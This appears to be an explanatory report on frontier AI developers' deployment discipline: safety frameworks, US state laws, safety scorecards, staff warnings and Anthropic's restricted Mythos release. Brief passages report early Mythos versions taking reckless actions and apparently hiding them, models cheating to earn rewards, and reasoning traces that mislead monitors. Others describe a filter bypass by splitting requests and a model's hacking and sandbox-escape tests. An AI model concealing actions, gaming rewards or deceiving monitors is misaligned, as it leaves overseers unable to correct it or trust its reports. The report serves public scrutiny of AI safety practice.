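# How AI developers differ in deployment discipline: safety frameworks, release decisions and competitive pressure

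## Safety frameworks and the release decisions they govern

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models, known as frontier models, can also help people do serious harm, for example by finding weaknesses in computer networks or explaining how to make a pathogen. Developers don't know in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, so they train it, test it and then decide who may use it and when.

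Developers differ a good deal in deployment discipline, the degree to which safety evidence determines when, to whom and with what safeguards they make a model available. Many large developers describe how they intend to make these decisions in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### From training to general release

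A new model passes through roughly six stages. The order varies between companies, and internal use often begins before testing is complete.

1. Training. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, using very large amounts of data. Staff can test intermediate versions along the way. The developer can pause the run, or put off starting it.
2. Internal deployment. The developer's own staff and systems use the model, largely for coding and research. No customer has seen it yet, but a thief could already steal the weights, and the model could already act against its operators' wishes. The developer can restrict this use or postpone it until test results are in.
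3. Dangerous-capability tests. Staff measure how much the model could help with, say, a cyberattack. A bad result can stop the release or make it wait for stronger safeguards.
4. External testing. People outside the company repeat or extend the tests and try to defeat the safeguards. The developer usually decides how much access they get and for how long, and whether their findings move the launch date.
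5. Restricted release. Chosen users get the model first, usually while the developer tests its safeguards or outsiders prepare. The developer can keep the model at this stage for as long as it likes.
6. General release. Anyone can sign up for the model, and the developer publishes a system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. If it releases open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, it can do neither, so this is its last chance to stop.

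### What a safety framework contains

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' safety frameworks in detail, quoting them side by side. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

A safety framework starts with a list of risk areas. Most lists include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which a model speeds up the development of AI itself. Google DeepMind also covers manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). xAI and the Korean company Naver include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. OpenAI listed persuasion in March 2025 but had dropped it by December. The list matters because a framework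 does not require its developer to test for risks it leaves out.

For each area, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of one without human intervention. Most thresholds are defined in words. Microsoft argues that qualitative wording is more flexible while risk assessment is still developing, whereas xAI and Magic, a small coding company, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check scores more easily, but a benchmark can miss the ability that matters, and the developer usually picks the benchmark.

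Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Some limit misuse by filtering requests, monitoring use and restricting access. Others protect the weights, since a thief who has them can run the model without filters. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A developer may also have promised to stop if its safeguards are inadequate. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Such a promise can include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax it because of what rivals do.

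The least clear part of a safety framework is often who makes the release decision. Commonly, an internal safety group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and senior executives make the final decision. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades the companies, found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked clear decision authority, numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026 and, according to METR's *Published company policies*, has since reached version 3.4.

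### An invented example

Suppose an invented developer, Halden, has a safety framework with a cyber threshold that a model crosses if it can break into a well-defended company network from start to finish without expert help. Halden tests for this with ten simulated networks and counts three successful break-ins as a crossing. Above the threshold, the framework requires strong protection of the weights and a misuse filter that outside testers have failed to bypass in two weeks.

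On the first run, the new model breaks into one of the ten networks. One tester notices that the model had poor tools and gave up early. With better tools and more attempts, it breaks into four. Testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities is called elicitation, and only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include an intention to do it. Halden could have released the model on schedule with its ordinary safeguards if the first result had held, but now it cannot. The safety group reports the new result to the chief executive, who confines internal use to monitored machines.

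The weights are already secure enough, but the filter is new. Halden gives outside testers access, and on the fourth day they get past the filter by splitting an attack into small requests that each look harmless. The launch is nine days off and a rival released a comparable model the week before, but Halden postpones. Its engineers spend three weeks rebuilding the filter to check whole conversations, and the testers then fail to get past it in a second two-week test. Halden first opens the model to forty organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, and releases it to everybody else two months later.

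### From voluntary policies to law

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks; four more joined later. By March 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, and that month's edition of its *Common Elements* was the first to cover them all. METR's index from about that time, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* covers the same twelve companies, and SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the same month, also covers twelve. Between METR's two editions, however,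 xAI added conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia added conditions for halting development.

Three American states have since turned parts of this practice into law, all following the same template. California's SB 53 came first, with an effective date of 1 January 2026 according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

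At or before the release of a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, a crime or cyberattack the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The act also requires the developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, but a restricted release to customers apparently does, so the transparency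 report would be due at stage five in the list above.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds but lets it set them where it likes. The act prescribes no particular test or safeguard, and no official approves or blocks a release. It mainly works by making a company's own framework enforceable, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the act classifies as large. Enforceability also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

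New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the legislature in March 2026, closely follows California's law on what a developer must publish at release. But it sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and creates a new state office with broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York had both dropped that requirement.

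| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
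| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |

The sponsors of California's SB 53 removed its independent audit requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a State Assembly committee. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the findings. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance with the act, including whether the developer follows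 its own framework, so an auditor could pass a company that fully follows a weak one.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. A measure of the Code quoted by METR requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a developer whose model had passed every threshold would have none left at which to stop. Signatories also agree to release a model only if they find the systemic risk acceptable, which none of the three state laws requires. The company still defines the tiers and is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

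Congress has passed no comparable statute. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitment as self-regulation. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Actual practice may be stricter than the commitment. The MONITOR Act, one of three bills before Congress, would require official approval before a release, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

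### Why conduct counts as well as words

Halden could have published much the same framework and system card even if it had behaved quite differently. It could have stopped after the first run and reported a break-in on one network out of ten, or argued that four break-ins did not cross the threshold because simulated networks are easier to break into than real ones. California could then have fined it only by showing that it broke the framework's terms or made a materially misleading statement, and the act excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

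"Responds to risk" and "dismisses risk" therefore describe conduct more usefully than attitude. A developer responds to risk when an unwelcome result changes something an outsider can check, such as the launch date, the list of users or the safeguards. It dismisses risk when it skips the test, or when it gets an unwelcome result and carries on as planned without giving a reason that others can examine. Public promises still matter, because employees, customers and now state prosecutors can hold the company to them. But an executive who warns of catastrophe can approve a hasty launch the same week, and a company whose leaders scoff at such warnings may still test carefully. A company may also respond to risk with some models or in some months and dismiss it in others.

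A developer's conduct can be a misleading guide to its discipline too. Releasing a model on schedule does not show carelessness if the tests found no problems. A delay may come from a shortage of computing power, and a restricted release can also advertise the model's capabilities. The most informative cases are those in which a developer had a bad test result and a commercial reason to ignore it, and outsiders can verify what it did next. Such cases are fairly rare, partly because most of the record comes from the developers themselves.

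## How to judge whether a developer takes risk seriously

Outsiders seldom see a developer receive a bad test result, so they mostly have to judge it by what it publishes, what it promises and what its staff say. Several groups score developers on this material. The broadest of these assessments is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year.

### The AI Safety Index

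The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators. An indicator is a single practice or fact, such as whether outsiders get meaningful access to a model before its release. Institute staff collected company documents, research papers and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades against an absolute standard, so every company could earn an A.

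The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has actually run on its flagship models, including external testing.
- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the published framework and how much it commits the company to.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, along with the monitoring of models in internal use.
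- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about how models should behave, incident reporting, voluntary commitments and the company's stance on AI laws.

The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides which indicators matter most. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight.

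| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
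| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Between the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded eight companies, and the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also did worse. The July edition is the latest listed on the Index's web page. Its evidence stops in early June, so the grades don't reflect the break-ins by test models that several companies disclosed over the summer, or anything the companies did in the autumn.

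### Working through the scores

The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letters, in the order of the table, become 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published score is 2.66 because the institute calculates it from the reviewers' exact averages, which are rounded down to give the letters. The rounding is clearest in xAI's overall grade, which is an F even though its score of 0.65 is much closer to a D- (0.7). OpenAI's 2.28 also just misses a C+ (2.3), although it is described as a C+ in the text of the Index.

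The existential safety grade lowers every leading company's average, and a reader who cares mainly about today's releases might want to leave it out. Without it, Anthropic's grades average 2.8. xAI's grades convert to 0.7, 0, 1.0, 0, 0 and 1.0, which average 0.45 with existential safety and 0.54 without it, and xAI ranks seventh in both cases.

Without existential safety, xAI ranks seventh even allowing for rounding in the letter grades. An F can stand for any average below 0.7, so xAI's true average lies somewhere between 0.64 and 0.78. By the same calculation, Alibaba's is at least 0.90 and DeepSeek's at most 0.56. The order of the two companies just above xAI is much less certain, because Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01 in the published scores but trails it on the letter grades.

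The lower part of the ranking changes if only risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance are counted, the three domains that bear most directly on how a company decides to release a model. Averaging the letter grades for those domains gives Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.2, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.43, the same order as before. But xAI moves up to fifth with 0.57, ahead of Alibaba at 0.47 and Z.ai at 0.23. Much of both Chinese companies' overall score comes from a C- for current harms, a domain in which benchmark results count for a lot. Rounding could account for the small gap between xAI and Alibaba. These results suggest that the Index separates the top four from the rest fairly reliably but is a weak guide to the order of the three companies below them.

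The overall grade also covers matters outside deployment discipline. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, also faces questions about a reported link between its technology and the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work under "current harms", but that work reveals little about whether the company lets test results delay a launch. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that military use alone is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

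### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only the text of the safety frameworks. In its December 2025 study of twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries with decades of experience managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it deals with in exemplary fashion. Saying the company "will" do something earns more than saying it "may consider" doing it. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks).

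The scores range from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. But a company that copied the best provision any competitor had published for each criterion would score 51% overall and 75% in governance, where the median is 20%. A typical framework could therefore improve a good deal without any scientific advance. For example, only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

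SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The December figures for Anthropic are based on version 2.2 of its framework. Anthropic has since replaced that version with one that reviewers for the Index consider weaker on pausing, so the December figures are best read as a record of what companies had promised by late 2025.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, focused on what companies do about extreme risks and sorted their actions into seven weighted categories. Risk assessment counted for 27% of the total and preventing scheming for 21%. A scheming model pretends to be well behaved while undermining safety measures to gain power. The other categories covered safety research, misuse, security against the most capable attackers, sharing information about risk, and planning. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

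| | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not rated | 1% |

All three assessments put Anthropic first and xAI below Meta, but they disagree about Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch placed it four points above OpenAI, even though OpenAI scored higher on risk assessment and on sharing information about risk. Most of DeepMind's lead came from one category, safety research that a company publishes or supports. DeepMind scored 56% there and OpenAI 37%. Because the category has a weight of 14%, that difference accounts for 2.7 of the 3.6 points between them before rounding. Safety research is valuable, but a company can do a lot of it without ever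 changing when it releases a model.

SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind about four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and more detailed plans for monitoring models after release, whereas DeepMind's relies more on wording that leaves room for discretion. SaferAI's ratings also give no credit for research or system cards, which help DeepMind in other ratings. The one-point gap is too small to show that Meta's framework is better, because scores on each criterion move in steps of 10 or 25 points, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about them.

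The scorecards' agreement on the top companies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the three share material. The institute took its safety framework indicators and much of the evidence behind them from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of research in its existential safety domain. SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ratings. Stein-Perlman calls his scores and weights largely judgment calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he describes the site as mostly a collection of information, though he thinks the numbers are much better than nothing.

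### What the scorecards cannot see

All three depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with careful habits and terse documents may score too low, while one with detailed promises and poor follow-through may score too high. Access to unpublished material can change an assessment. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026, examples withheld from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

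Some important practices leave hardly any public evidence. For example, the institute does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect this. One of the ten for information sharing records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be controlled. Neither has much to do with how a company releases models, but their direct effect on the overall grade is small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, those two would make up a thirtieth of the grade, or about 0.14 points at most, which is less than the gap between any two of the top four companies.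 A general leaning among the reviewers could matter more, but outsiders cannot check for one because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

One member of the review panel found that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they choose which risks to test. The institute links this to the charge of "safety-washing", that companies market their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If the charge is right, a long system card can work as advertising. The tests it describes may still be sound, but an outsider can learn little from the number of tests unless a bad result could have stopped the release.

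The reviewers also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements about safety that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This is a good reason to discount what leaders say, although the Index itself has an indicator for whether they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Much of the evidence for the mismatch concerns lobbying rather than releases.

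Direct testing of released models avoids some of these problems. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on new models and publishes every result. It keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attack had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards against chemical weapons in Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4% chance in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can use these figures without having to trust Google or OpenAI. But because the tests are run on models after release, they can't show whether the developer knew of a weakness beforehand, or whether it would have delayed the release if the figure had been worse.

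### Evidence from staff

Employees see much of what the scorecards miss, including test results left out of system cards and the arguments about how to respond to those results. Whether they can report a problem depends partly on the company's whistleblowing policy, which sets out how they can raise concerns and what protection they get.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy when the institute collected its evidence. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details in the survey or published related rules. The reviewers gave credit for anonymous reporting channels and for policies that explicitly cover breaches of the safety framework and misleading statements to regulators. The policies are much weaker on what happens after somebody files a report, and even the leaders score at or near zero on investigation standards and on checks that the system works.

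A good policy does not guarantee that staff are treated well. The reviewers found that several companies' records did not match their policies, most sharply at Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. They found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but disagreed about how to interpret this. Staff at those companies may have had nothing to report, or they may have lacked a safe way to report it.

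Some employees have publicly criticised how their companies handle risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies.

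People who resign usually give up a lot, which is a reason to believe they are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. A general warning about extinction also doesn't identify a release that should have been delayed. Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because he oversaw documents that outsiders rely on. Bengio's advice has a drawback, because former employees may speak more freely but no longer see new test results, and a company that loses its most worried staff has fewer people left to object to a launch.

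Mills (2026) gives the most detailed account of current staff opinion in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be released safely. Some want to keep such models inside the company, and others want to stop training new ones.

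The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Second, monitors have depended on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models reportedly show less of it or write a misleading version. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

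In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson gave the example that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. This example is more useful than a statement of intent because such a delay loses a company time and money. But the article gives no dates, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason.

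Mills's sources are anonymous, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagree with them. These warnings come from the two companies with the highest grades in the Index. Those companies may have the most dangerous models, or they may employ more people who worry about safety and feel able to say so. Counting warnings would therefore penalise companies for having outspoken staff. It makes more sense to treat a warning as a lead and look for the decision it concerns.

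### Tests to apply to the cases

None of the Index's 37 indicators directly covers whether a bad result ever changed a release. The following questions do, or come close, and outsiders can at least sometimes answer them from dated documents, independent tests or the accounts of people who were present. If there is no evidence, the answer is "unknown", which counts as a failure only if the company had promised to publish the information.

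1. Has a test result delayed, narrowed or cancelled a release at a cost? Halden's postponement in the invented example would pass this test. A delay to a launch that nobody expected would count for less.
2. Who can stop a release, and have they ever done it? At OpenAI the leadership can override the internal safety group, according to the Index's reviewers, who could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives.
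3. Does the company publish unfavourable results? The best evidence is a failure that outsiders would probably not have discovered, reported with the figures from before the repair as well as after it.
4. Could external testing have changed the outcome? Testers need adequate access, time before the launch and the freedom to publish. Payment matters too: the Index's reviewers thought that compensation from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited testers' independence. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions about the field's independence remain open.
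5. Did the tests come before broad internal use? OpenAI told the institute that external testing had finished only after a period of such use. No other company disclosed how the two were related.
6. When did the company change its framework, and did it explain why? Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. A threshold that moves shortly after a model crosses it is much more suspicious than one that moves a year earlier.
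7. After something went wrong, who reported it first, and what did the company change? A developer that discloses an incident before journalists find it, and then alters its tests or safeguards in ways others can check, is responding to risk even if the incident itself was serious.

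## Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, and said it would not offer the model to the public. The main reason was that the model was very good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations and published a 244-page system card. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can read the test results that led a developer to restrict a release.

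### What the tests found

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company held an early version back from widespread internal use for 24 hours while staff checked whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic had never done this before. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Staff later found problems in the company's safety processes. During testing and initial internal use, early versions occasionally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases appeared to hide that they had done so.

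The older cyber tests had become too easy. Anthropic ran 35 hacking-competition exercises from the Cybench benchmark, and Mythos Preview solved every one on all ten attempts. In CyberGym, a harder benchmark, a model must reproduce a known flaw in a real open-source project from a general description of it. Mythos Preview scored 83% across 1,507 such tasks, with one try at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

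Anthropic used the Firefox browser to test whether Mythos Preview could exploit known flaws. It gave the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and allowed five attempts at each. For full marks, the model had to run its own code on the machine and copy a secret file. Opus 4.6 had earlier produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so reliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed those and ran the test again. Across the two tests, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

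These attacks would not have worked on an ordinary user's computer, because the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. But with little human guidance, Mythos Preview also found flaws that the makers of major operating systems and browsers didn't know about, and it often turned them into working attacks. Anthropic says it restricted the release because of these findings.

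External testers reached a similar view, concluding that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. It was the first model to complete their simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a well-configured sandbox with current security updates. The simulated networks had no active defenders, which made them easier to attack than many real ones. But the model was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so a determined attacker might have got further.

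### Who received access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the partners were organisations that maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, which in practice meant finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. The model cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A commenter in a forum thread on the *System Card* calculated that this was five times the price of Opus.

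Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws by the time of the announcement. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and another in the video software FFmpeg for 16. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls the restriction justified and describes its purpose as giving the whole software industry time to prepare. The number of flaws found is only a rough measure of the benefit, since a flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it and users install the update.

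Anthropic monitored the partners with misuse classifiers, programs that watch a model's activity for signs of harmful use. They sorted requests into three groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm
- high-risk uses with some legitimate purpose, such as turning a flaw into a working attack
- uses that are mostly legitimate, such as looking for flaws

For Glasswing partners, the classifiers only raised alerts, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Protection therefore depended on choosing partners well and detecting misuse afterwards. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block all of the first group and most of the second.

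### Fable 5 and the Commerce Department's order

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public with safeguards against misuse. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the later 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines risky requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to an Opus model, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview restricted to the Glasswing partners.

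On 12 June, a few days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the letter required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic went further and shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company may have had little choice, since it could hardly check every user's nationality overnight.

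The government never published the order, and most of what outsiders know about its grounds comes from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports the company's account that officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, and that this did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The Standing (2026), a site that tracks government action against critics, records this reply and classes the order as retaliation for Anthropic's limits on the use of its AI.

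The order also had an uncertain legal basis. Export-control law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying it to the mere use of a model unprecedented. In a statement quoted in EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

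The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after eighteen days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). The suspension is evidence of almost nothing about Anthropic's deployment discipline, because the company did not choose it. It is also weak evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were poor. A better test would be to run the disputed technique on Fable 5 and rival public models and compare the flaws they find. If only Fable 5 found serious ones, the government's action would have had some justification.

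### How Anthropic's current policy works

Mythos Preview was the first model with a system card written under version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to an "AI Safety Level" and its safeguards. Version 3 keeps thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgement of how much risk the company's models pose with safeguards in place. It also drops Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

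The system card assesses four risk areas under the policy. The thresholds in this table are those of April 2026.

| Risk area | Threshold | Mythos Preview, April | All models, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Hard to judge; risk very low with safeguards | Raised, but no higher than low |
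| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Not crossed; risk low | Low |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Has enough access and autonomy to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Applies; risk very low, but higher than before | Low |
| Automated research | Compresses two years of progress into one | Not crossed | Low, with less confidence |

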